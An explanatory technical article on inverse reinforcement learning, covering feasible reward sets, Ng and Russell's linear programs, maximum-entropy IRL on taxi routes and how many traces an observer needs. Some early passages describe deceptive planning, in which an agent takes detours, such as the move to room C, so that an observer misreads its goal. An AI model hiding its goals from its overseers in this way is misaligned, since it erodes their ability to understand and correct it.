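# Inferring an Agent's Goal from One Behaviour Trace or Many: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deception

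## What a behaviour trace can say about a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, an animal, a robot or a computer program. An observer assumes something about how the agent turns goals into behaviour, then looks for a goal that would account for the record. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, mention two different uses. In one, researchers recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded helicopter flights and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. In the other, the observer learns a perimeter patrol's preferences and route in order to get past it. The patrol, unlike the pilot, has a reason to hide this information.

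### States, actions and rewards

Most work on IRL models the agent with a Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step. A *state* is the situation at one moment. For a car merging onto a freeway, the state is its position and speed and those of the car beside it. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking. The *dynamics* give the probability of every possible next state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

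The *reward function* $R$ gives a number to each state or action and formally represents the agent's goal. Arora and Doshi write one by hand for the merging car, giving +1 to an action that brings its speed closer to its neighbour's near the junction and −1 to an action that does the opposite. They point out that this captures only one aspect of a good merge. A car could match its neighbour's speed and still pull in too close. People try to infer rewards from behaviour partly because good rewards are hard to write down.

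A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The agent values a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ at

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action, possibly at random, in every state, including those it never enters. A *trace* is the sequence of states and actions recorded in one run, and it reveals the policy only in the states the agent visited. Many papers call a trace a "trajectory", or a "demonstration" when a learning algorithm receives it as data. The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value.

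Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. In chess the reward is easy to state (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and a program can find a strong policy by playing itself repeatedly. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer who knows the states, the actions and usually the dynamics looks for the reward that best explains a policy or some traces. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Economists had by then been working for years on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at much the same equations.

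### Where the question of one trace comes from

Some agents have reason to keep their reward private. A military commander moving troops, for example, wants them to arrive without an enemy guessing the destination. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, built agents that pursue one reward while making it hard for an observer to tell which reward it is. *AI Deception* (2025) describes this kind of deception as the dual problem of IRL, in which the agent produces behaviour meant to resist or mislead the inference that IRL performs.

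Liu and colleagues distinguish deception from IRL in two ways. Their agent has to deceive over a single trace, whereas IRL works from a set of traces or from a known optimal policy. Their observer also picks from a set of possible reward functions, whereas IRL starts from all reward functions. They justify the smaller set by arguing that an observer who expects strategic deception usually has some idea of the actor's likely goals. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) extended the method to environments whose dynamics the agent does not know in advance. They kept only the contrast in the number of traces and stated it more strongly, writing that IRL "requires many behaviour traces". Most methods for hiding a destination still focus on one-shot encounters with an observer who does not learn, according to *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against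 Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

It is too strong to say that IRL requires many traces. Rawat and Rust write the input to IRL as $N$ trajectories, and their problem statement does not rule out $N = 1$. The important questions are how much an observer can conclude from one trace and what kind of extra data would allow a stronger conclusion. Liu and colleagues do not distinguish between varied and repeated traces. They describe the data for IRL as traces from "a variety of circumstances" but, a few lines later, give the example of a person who completes the same task many times. An observer can easily have many traces of the same task without having any from other circumstances, or the reverse.

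### Three rooms

A very small environment is enough to show how these differ. It has three rooms, A, B and C. At each step the agent can stay where it is or walk to either of the other rooms, and the move always succeeds. It then collects the reward of the room it is in, $R(A)$, $R(B)$ or $R(C)$. The observer knows the layout and that the agent always acts optimally, but not the three rewards. The observer sees one trace: A, B, B, B.

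Every room is one step from every other, so the best future available to the agent is the same wherever it stands. Call the value of that future $V$. From any room, the Q-value of moving to room $x$ (or of staying, if the agent is already in $x$) is

$$Q(x) = R(x) + \gamma V.$$

The term $\gamma V$ is the same for all three choices, so it cancels when they are compared. When the agent moves from A to B, the observer therefore learns that $R(B) \ge R(A)$ and $R(B) \ge R(C)$. Each time the agent then stays in B, the observer learns the same two inequalities, so the moves after the first add no information.

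The inequalities are weak because an optimal agent may choose B in a tie. Even a reward of zero for all three rooms satisfies them, since it makes every trace optimal. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that such degenerate rewards can explain any behaviour.

An observer can at most recover the relative size of two gaps, $a = R(B) - R(A)$ and $c = R(B) - R(C)$, because adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change what the agent does. The trace shows only that neither gap is negative. The *feasible set*, meaning all the reward functions compatible with the behaviour, is therefore a quadrant of the plane with axes $a$ and $c$. It includes the rewards (0, 1, 0.5) for A, B and C, and also (0.5, 1, 0). With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best future is worth 10 to an agent with either set of rewards. In room A, the first agent's Q-values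 are 9 for staying, 10 for moving to B and 9.5 for moving to C. The second agent's are 9.5, 10 and 9. Both agents walk to B and stay there, even though they rank A and C in opposite orders.

### What would settle A against C

Running the agent again from room A produces the same trace, A, B, B, so a thousand runs give the observer the same two inequalities as one. Starting in another room doesn't help, because the agent goes from C to B and stays in B if it starts there. Even an observer who knew the complete policy couldn't rank A against C. More observations would help slightly if the agent tossed a coin between equally good rooms. A long run of visits to B alone would then persuade the observer that B is strictly the best, but A and C would still be unranked against each other.

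It is the assumption of perfect optimality that makes repetition useless here. Suppose instead that the agent sometimes errs, and errs more often when the error is cheap. Over many runs it will stray into its second-best room more often than into its worst, and a patient observer can count. Rawat and Rust give the formula for the standard model of such an agent, and in the three rooms it comes down to

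$$\log \frac{P(\text{go to A})}{P(\text{go to C})} = \frac{R(A) - R(C)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how noisy the choices are. More traces help, then, to the extent that the agent makes informative mistakes, and the observer has to assume something about those mistakes before the counts mean anything.

Changing the environment works faster than repeating the same trace. If the observer locks room B and starts the agent in A, the agent's next move shows how it ranks A against C, which a thousand repetitions of the original trace could not show. The limit on repetition also applies to imperfect agents. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study experts whose choices are partly random. In their setting, some components of the reward cannot be identified under one set of dynamics, however many traces the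 observer collects, but two sufficiently different sets can be enough.

The observer can also infer more from the same behaviour by starting with fewer candidate rewards. If the observer already knows that the agent cares about exactly one room, the only possible rewards are 1 for that room and 0 for the others, and the single step from A to B identifies the goal completely. If the candidates are the six strict rankings of the three rooms, the same step rules out four and leaves two, B-A-C and B-C-A. If all reward functions are candidates, the step again leaves the whole quadrant.

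Of the two differences that Liu and colleagues describe, having a single trace makes the observer's job harder, but having a short list of candidate goals makes it easier, sometimes by much more. An observer with one trace and three candidate destinations can identify the goal exactly, while an IRL algorithm with a million traces from one environment and no list cannot rank A against C. A summary of how the fields differ therefore needs to include the list as well as the number of traces.

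These inferences assume that the agent is honest. An agent that wants only to be in B might go to C first to mislead the observer, leaving the trace A, C, B, B. An observer who assumes optimality infers $R(C) \ge R(B)$ from the move to C and $R(B) \ge R(C)$ from the move to B, and concludes that the agent values the two rooms equally. If the observer considers only the three single-room goals, none of them makes both moves optimal, so the observer has to give up either that list or the assumption of optimality.

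### Why an observer would want the reward

An observer can often predict an agent's next move without inferring what the agent values. After seeing A, B, B, B, for example, the observer can reasonably predict B. *Behaviour cloning* methods work this way, fitting a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions without using a reward.

One argument for inferring a reward, instead of only copying a policy, is that the reward may still be useful when circumstances change. Villin and colleagues write that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics under which the observer collected the data, while a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. Arora and Doshi note that even a slight change, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, may make a copied policy unusable. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".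 The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line to explain why a self-driving car might learn a reward from human drivers.

Rawat and Rust report a 2018 experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" robot and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an imitation method, whose learned signal depended on the original dynamics, failed completely. When they used a reward recovered by IRL, the ant developed a new crawling gait.

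Their other example comes from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data give almost no evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers needed the estimated preferences to support the claim that citizens could be better off, because even an accurate forecast of car sales would not have been enough.

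Unfortunately, the remaining ambiguity about the reward can lead to wrong predictions in a new environment. The agents with rewards (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 0) are indistinguishable as long as room B is open. If B is locked, the first settles in C and the second in A, so an observer who had picked the wrong reward from the feasible set would confidently predict the wrong room. Rawat and Rust state more generally that rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well under one set of dynamics can imply different behaviour under another. They add that some predictions still hold because every reward in the feasible set implies them. Locking room C, for example, doesn't change the prediction, since the agent can still go to B and B is still at least as good as A. How much of the reward an observer needs to recover therefore depends on which rooms might be locked.

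## A grid world where the whole policy is known

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998 without proposing an algorithm for it. According to Adams, Cody and Beling's *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2022), Russell's observer has the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the first methods for estimating the reward. In the first two of its three algorithms, the observer knows the dynamics and the agent's entire policy, but only in one environment.

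Few real observers know a whole policy, but this case shows the limit of what an observer can learn from traces. Traces are samples from a policy, so even infinitely many of them can reveal at most the policy. If two rewards lead to the same policy in some environment, no number of traces from that environment can distinguish them.

### When a reward makes a policy optimal

Suppose the environment has $n$ states, and write the reward as a column $R$ of $n$ numbers, one per state. The agent collects $R(s)$ for being in state $s$. (In the three rooms it collected the reward of the room it entered, but the difference doesn't affect which action is best.) For each action $a$, the dynamics form an $n \times n$ table $P_a$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that $a$ takes the agent from state $i$ to state $j$. To keep the notation short, Ng and Russell relabel the actions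 so that the policy's choice is $a_1$ in every state, even if $a_1$ means "north" in one state and "east" in another. They proved that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $I$ is the identity matrix. The left-hand side is a column of $n$ numbers that must all be nonnegative, so there is one inequality for each pair of state and alternative action.

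The second and third factors together are the value of following the policy. Let $V$ be the column of total discounted rewards that the agent expects from each starting state. Each total is the reward now plus the discounted total from the next state on, which gives

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the inverse as $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$. Row $i$ of this sum gives how often an agent starting in state $i$ visits each state, with later visits counting for less.

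If the agent takes some other action $a$ once and then returns to its policy, it still collects $R(s)$ in the current state, so that term cancels and only the value of the next state matters. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the requirement in this way to $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition.

A policy is optimal if no single change of action increases the expected return. To see why, take a plan that departs from such a policy several times. From its last departure onward, the plan differs from the policy by one action, so undoing that departure doesn't lower the return. The same argument then applies to each earlier departure, back to the first. It also covers plans with endless departures, because discounting makes the distant ones negligible.

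### Two rooms by hand

Take two rooms, A and B, and two moves, "stay" and "switch". The policy is to go to B and remain there, so $a_1$ means "switch" in A and "stay" in B. The alternative $a$ is the opposite move in each room. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (I - 0.9 P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

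An agent that starts in A spends one step there and then the discounted equivalent of nine steps in B, so $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$. An agent that starts in B stays there, so $V(B) = 10R(B)$. Both rows of $P_{a_1} - P_a$ are $(-1, 1)$, so both inequalities reduce to $V(B) - V(A) \ge 0$. This difference equals $10R(B) - R(A) - 9R(B) = R(B) - R(A)$, so the policy is optimal exactly when $R(B) \ge R(A)$. The same condition holds for any other discount factor.

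The rewards (0, 1), (5, 6) and (−3, 0) all pass this test. The all-zero reward passes here and in every other environment, for every policy, because any matrix times a zero vector is a zero vector. Any constant reward passes too, because an agent that receives the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer one move to another.

Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one turns $\ge$ into $>$ and excludes the all-zero reward. Skanda Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, explains that this doesn't help much because rewards arbitrarily close to zero remain. For example, if (0, 1) passes the strict test, so does (0, 0.001).

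### The feasible set

The rewards that satisfy the condition make up the feasible set, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that even exact knowledge of the expert's policy does not identify the true reward. In the two-room example, the feasible set is half of the plane. In a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, the condition gives up to 75 inequalities (three alternative moves in each of 25 squares) on 25 unknown numbers. The sum of two rewards that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them, as does any positive multiple of either reward. The feasible set is therefore a cone that extends without limit from the all-zero reward.

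The width of the cone depends on the policy. Suppose the agent in the two rooms stays wherever it starts. Staying in A requires $R(A) \ge R(B)$ and staying in B requires $R(B) \ge R(A)$, so the rewards must be equal and the feasible set shrinks from half a plane to a line. The observer then knows that the agent is indifferent between the rooms, which is everything that matters about its goal. Komanduru and Honorio classify problems by how many rewards are consistent with the policy, and their first class contains policies that are optimal only under the zero reward. Taken literally, this class is empty when rewards depend only on the state, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward. If constant rewards are set aside, the class contains the policies that only an indifferent agent would follow.

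For years, most methods picked one reward from the feasible set and discarded the rest. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) traces the set back to early work that used it only implicitly. More recent research estimates the whole set. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the estimate's error with the Hausdorff metric, which is small only if every reward in the true set has a close neighbour in the estimated set and vice versa. Even a very accurate estimate by this measure can contain rewards that rank the states in opposite orders, if the true set does.

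*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in one standard model, agents that choose partly at random also leave a feasible set of rewards, even if the observer knows the exact probability of every action. Observing more than one agent can make the set smaller. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several demonstrators, none of them optimal, and proves that the feasible set can only shrink as their number grows. The gain comes from comparing different policies, which repeated traces of one policy don't allow.

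### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell wanted a single reward as output, so they added two preferences of their own. The first is for rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best action by a wide margin. The second is for small, simple rewards. Together they give the following problem, where $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of $P_a$:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \; - \; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

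The solution must satisfy the optimality condition, and no reward may exceed a fixed size $R_{\max}$. Without this bound, scaling up the rewards could increase the margin without limit. The penalty $\lVert R \rVert_1$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards and tends to push many of them to exactly zero. The objective and constraints can be written as linear expressions, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

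The three rooms from the first section show the effect of these preferences. The agent goes to B from everywhere and stays there. In each room, its move beats the next-best one by the smaller of the two gaps $R(B) - R(A)$ and $R(B) - R(C)$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the program maximises three times this smaller gap minus $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards. The solution for A, B and C is (−1, 1, −1) when $\lambda$ is below 1.5, (0, 1, 0) when it is between 1.5 and 3, and all zeros above 3. Ng and Russell observed that such a sudden drop to zero happens in general, and Vaidyanath concludes that the best $\lambda$ is just below the value where it happens. Here that choice gives the simple reward (0, 1, 0).

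But the program assigns A and C equal rewards for every $\lambda$. If the agent's actual reward is (0, 1, 0.5), the program still returns (0, 1, 0), which gives the wrong prediction once room B is locked. The equality comes entirely from the two preferences, and the behaviour contains no evidence for it. Later methods use other criteria, such as maximum entropy, to choose among rewards.

### The grid and the mountain car

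Ng and Russell's first experiment used a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner, and the only reward, worth 1, is in the upper-right corner. The agent can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction. The observer gets the dynamics and the optimal policy for all 25 squares. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, reproduces the results for penalties of $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1.05$. The Gradient describes the recovered reward as becoming simpler as the penalty grows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public replication by Shaz-5, also obtained a reward close to the true one.

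This success depends a lot on the choice of test, because the true reward is zero in 24 of the 25 squares and the penalty favours rewards like that. The margin alone is less reliable. In the squares on the diagonal from start to goal, north and east are equally good by symmetry, so the true reward has a margin of zero there, and a false reward that breaks the ties may well score higher. If the agent had also cared a little about several other squares, but not enough to change its policy, the program would have received the same input and returned the same output.

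In the second experiment, a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until it arrives. The state consists of the car's position and speed, which vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states and the observer can't solve for a separate reward in each. Ng and Russell instead wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions,

$$R(s) = \alpha_1 \phi_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_d \phi_d(s),$$

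and solved for the weights $\alpha_i$. For the car they used 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped curves over its position. They checked the optimality condition only in a large sample of states. Since perhaps no weighted sum of the chosen functions makes the policy exactly optimal, they also allowed violations, at double weight: a margin $x$ counts as $x$ if it is positive and as $2x$ if it is negative. In Shaz-5's account, the recovered reward captures the structure of the true one. The observer had ruled out a great deal in advance, however, including any reward that depends on speed.

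### When the observer has only traces

The third algorithm drops the assumption that the observer knows the policy. The observer instead has a set of traces from a fixed starting point $s_0$ and a simulator for running other policies. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the functions $\phi_i$, the value of a policy is also a weighted sum, with the same weights $\alpha_i$. For each $\phi_i$, the observer adds up its discounted values along each trace and averages the totals across traces. Multiplying each average by its weight and adding the results gives an estimate of the value of the agent's policy under any candidate reward.

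The algorithm then goes round a loop:

1. Simulate a random policy and estimate its value in the same way.
2. Use a linear program to find bounded weights under which the agent's policy beats all the rival policies found so far by as much as possible, with violations again at double weight.
3. Compute the best policy for the resulting reward, add it to the rivals, and return to step 2.

Vaidyanath describes an observer who stops when satisfied with the result. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) judges the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but still an important first step.

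Ng and Russell tested their method on a continuous version of the grid, a 1-by-1 square. Each move covers 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, and the reward is 1 in the region where both coordinates are at least 0.8. They used 225 bell-shaped functions and 5,000 traces of 30 steps for each policy. The best policy for the recovered reward differed from the true optimal policy by 3–10%, but it earned about as much under the true reward. The recovered reward is therefore good enough to produce competent behaviour in the same square, but so would many other rewards in the feasible set be.

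When the observer has traces instead of the full policy, the values are averages with sampling error, and the algorithm compares the agent with only a handful of rival policies. The original condition covers every possible policy, and a 5 × 5 grid with four moves has about $10^{15}$ deterministic ones. If the observer also has to estimate the dynamics, the recovered reward may not even make the policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio tested this for Ng and Russell's first program in small random environments, estimating the dynamics from samples and checking whether the recovered reward made the policy optimal under the true dynamics. The program did far worse than their own method, which succeeded in almost every trial once it had enough samples. A likely reason is that their method requires a clear margin in every state, while Ng and Russell's maximises the sum of the margins and can leave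 some at zero, where a small error in the dynamics is enough to reverse the inequality.

More data reduces these errors, but it can't show what the agent would do in states it never visits. Suppose three rooms, B, D and E, lie in a row, with rewards 1, −5 and 1.1, and the agent starts in B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in B is worth 10, while crossing D to reach E is worth only 5.41, so every trace is B, B, B. The full policy also includes what the agent would do in D, which is go to E, and from this an observer could infer that $R(E) \ge R(B)$. The observer could also infer this from a single trace that starts in D, but not from any number of traces that start in B.

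## Taxi routes and the number of traces needed

An agent that never leaves room B gives the observer the same trace every time. Taxi drivers are more informative because their passengers send them all over a city. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh to work out what drivers trade off when they choose a route. The records cover 12 weeks, with over 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles of driving.

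The researchers cut the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used 20% of the remaining trips, about 1,850 traces, for training and the other 7,403 for testing. The states are the more than 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh, and the actions are the roughly 900,000 transitions between them. A turn always leads to the same road, so the dynamics are deterministic, and the observer can get them from a map.

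Trips end in different places, so strictly speaking each destination makes a slightly different environment. Ziebart and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same across destinations, and they learn one reward for all 25 drivers together. That reward is a weighted sum of 22 features, which count the miles driven on roads of each type, speed class and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The observer then has to find 22 weights instead of 300,000 separate rewards.

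### Matching the counts

Let $f(\zeta)$ be the feature counts of a trace $\zeta$, and let $\theta$ be the reward weights, so that the trace earns a total reward of $\theta \cdot f(\zeta)$. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner whose average feature counts equal the expert's earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are, because the average reward is the weights times the average counts. The learner can therefore do as well as the expert without finding out what the expert wants.

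However, many different patterns of driving can match the same feature totals. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same drivers, gives the example of a hypothetical driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that one.

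Maximum-entropy IRL chooses, among all the probability distributions over routes that match the counts, the one that spreads probability most evenly. With deterministic dynamics, this distribution has the form

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta \cdot f}$ over all possible routes. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The all-zero reward, which made every policy optimal in the grid world, now predicts that drivers take all routes equally often, and a few sensible trips are enough to count against it.

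The observer then looks for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The gradient of the average log-probability, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

$$\tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f(\zeta),$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average of the observed counts. It is the observed counts minus the counts that the model expects. The procedure is:

1. Start with any weights and compute the expected counts.
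2. Raise the weight of each feature that the drivers used more than the model expects, and lower the weight of each feature that they used less.
3. Repeat until the two sets of counts agree.

With deterministic dynamics, the search cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. Listing every route would take far too long, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each road segment.

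Suppose two routes differ only in that one crosses a bridge, and the driver takes the bridge on 60 trips out of 100. With a bridge weight of 0, the model predicts 50 crossings, so the gradient per trip is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the weight goes up. It settles at $\log 1.5 \approx 0.405$, where the model predicts 60 crossings.

In an older model of imperfect drivers, the driver picks an action at each junction with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's Q-value. Such a driver is called *Boltzmann-rational*. Ziebart and colleagues compare this model with maximum entropy on three equally good routes, where the first junction separates route 3 from the other two and a later junction separates routes 1 and 2. The older model gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third. The older model can therefore give a route a lower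 probability than an equally good one just because it passes more junctions.

The 2008 paper handled random dynamics with an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, deals with randomness properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL.

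### How well the weights predict routes

For each test trip, Ziebart and colleagues gave the models the start and the destination and compared the predicted route with the real one.

| Method | Distance in common with the real route | Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Junction by junction, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
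| Junction by junction, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum margin planning finds weights under which the recorded routes score better than all others by a clear margin, so it works badly if drivers are inconsistent. The maximum-entropy model performs significantly better than every other model, but its lead over the junction-by-junction models is small. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route comes from learning preferences at all. The average log-probability of real routes is also higher under the maximum-entropy model, at −6.85 compared with −7.91, which makes a typical route nearly three times as probable.

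These scores measure how well the model predicts behaviour. The learned weights can't be checked because nobody knows the drivers' true ones. The model also pools traces from drivers who may prefer different routes. In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose between seven routes for a familiar journey, and no route got more than 8 votes under any of six conditions, such as rush hour or snow. If taxi drivers disagree as much, some of the apparent errors that the model treats as noise are differences in taste.

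Once the observer has learned the weights from many trips, it can start guessing the destination of a new trip after seeing part of it. With 10% of a trip visible, the companion paper's best guess was off by 6.7 km on average, and with 90% visible the error fell to 3.3 km.

### What a single trip does to the counts

If the observer sees only one trip and it crosses the bridge, the observed count is 1 and the expected count is always below 1, so the gradient stays positive and the weight rises forever. The best fit is then a driver who always crosses the bridge, even if the real driver does so only 60% of the time. With $m$ trips, the observed share typically differs from the true 60% by about $0.49/\sqrt{m}$, which is 49 percentage points for one trip, 5 for a hundred and about 1 for 1,850.

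The same thing can happen to any feature that doesn't appear in the trace. The companion paper lists example counts for 5.6 miles of driving with no hard right turns. If this were the only data, the fitted weight for hard right turns would fall without limit. The researchers add a penalty on large weights to prevent this, but with so little data the penalty largely determines the answer. For example, after one bridge crossing, the estimated chance of crossing next time is 60% with a penalty of $0.5\,\theta^2$ and 84% with a penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$.

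Abbeel and Ng worked out how many traces are enough to make the counts reliable. They assume $k$ features with values between 0 and 1, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's expected total reward, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

traces. The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, each discounted count lies between 0 and 1, so the chance that its average over $m$ traces is off by more than $\tau$ is at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. With $k$ counts, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting $\tau = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\sqrt{k})$ and requiring this chance to be at most $\delta$ gives the formula. This uses up half of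 the permitted error $\varepsilon$, and the other half is for the learner's own failure to match the estimated counts exactly.

With 22 features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives nearly 30,000 traces. The total reward can't exceed 10 in this case, so $\varepsilon = 1$ allows an error of about a tenth of the maximum. That many traces are sufficient but not necessary, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in practice. In a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features, a few traces brought their learner close to the expert's performance.

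In a driving simulator, even one trace was enough. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to imitate each style from that single recording. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right lane and hit nobody, and the learned driver did nearly the same. Each recording contained 1,200 time steps with a stream of other cars, so a single trace showed the driver in similar situations repeatedly. The researchers also helped by picking a policy by eye from the candidates the algorithm produced.

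The learned weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a negative weight for the nice driver and a large positive one for the "nasty" driver, who tried to hit as many cars as possible. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone else, the weight on collisions was close to zero, even though this driver crashed often. But Abbeel and Ng's theorem doesn't guarantee sensible weights, since it covers only how well the learner performs.

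### Fifty-seven turns

Estimating weights is harder than choosing between two candidate rewards. Suppose a noisy agent comes to a junction once per trace. It turns left 60% of the time under reward 1 and 40% of the time under reward 2. The observer knows these numbers and initially considers the two rewards equally likely.

One left turn makes the odds 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of reward 1. A right turn makes them 1.5 to 1 the other way. To combine several traces, the observer multiplies the odds or, more conveniently, adds their logarithms. If reward 1 is the true one, each trace adds on average

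$$0.6 \log 1.5 - 0.4 \log 1.5 = 0.2 \log 1.5 \approx 0.081$$

to the log-odds. The unit is the *nat*, which just means that the logarithm is natural. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to $\log 99 \approx 4.595$ nats, so it takes about $4.595/0.081 \approx 57$ traces to get there.

The 57 is an average, and the number of traces needed varies widely by chance. The observer reaches odds of 99 to 1 only when left turns outnumber right turns by 12, and after 57 traces the lead is often smaller. There is a 6% chance that right turns are in the majority, in which case the evidence favours the wrong reward. Getting this chance below 1% takes about 130 traces.

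The number of traces needed also depends heavily on how differently the two rewards make the agent behave. If the agent turns left 90% of the time under one reward and 10% under the other, three traces are enough on average. At 55% and 45%, it takes 229, about four times as many as when the gap is 20 percentage points instead of 10. At 51% and 49%, it takes about 5,700.

If a left turn is optimal only under reward 1, one left turn by a perfect agent is enough to show that it is pursuing reward 1. When left is the best choice under both rewards, no trace changes the odds between them. This was the case for the two agents in the three rooms, whose rewards were (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 0).

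If these agents sometimes make mistakes, the observer can tell them apart. The table gives the number of choices needed, on average, to reach odds of 99 to 1 when the observer knows how noisy the agent is. As before, $\sigma$ measures the noise.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Share of choices that miss room B | Choices needed for 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.05 | 0.005% | about 10,100 |
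| 0.1 | 0.7% | about 138 |
| 0.3 | 18% | about 22 |
| 1 | 49% | about 76 |

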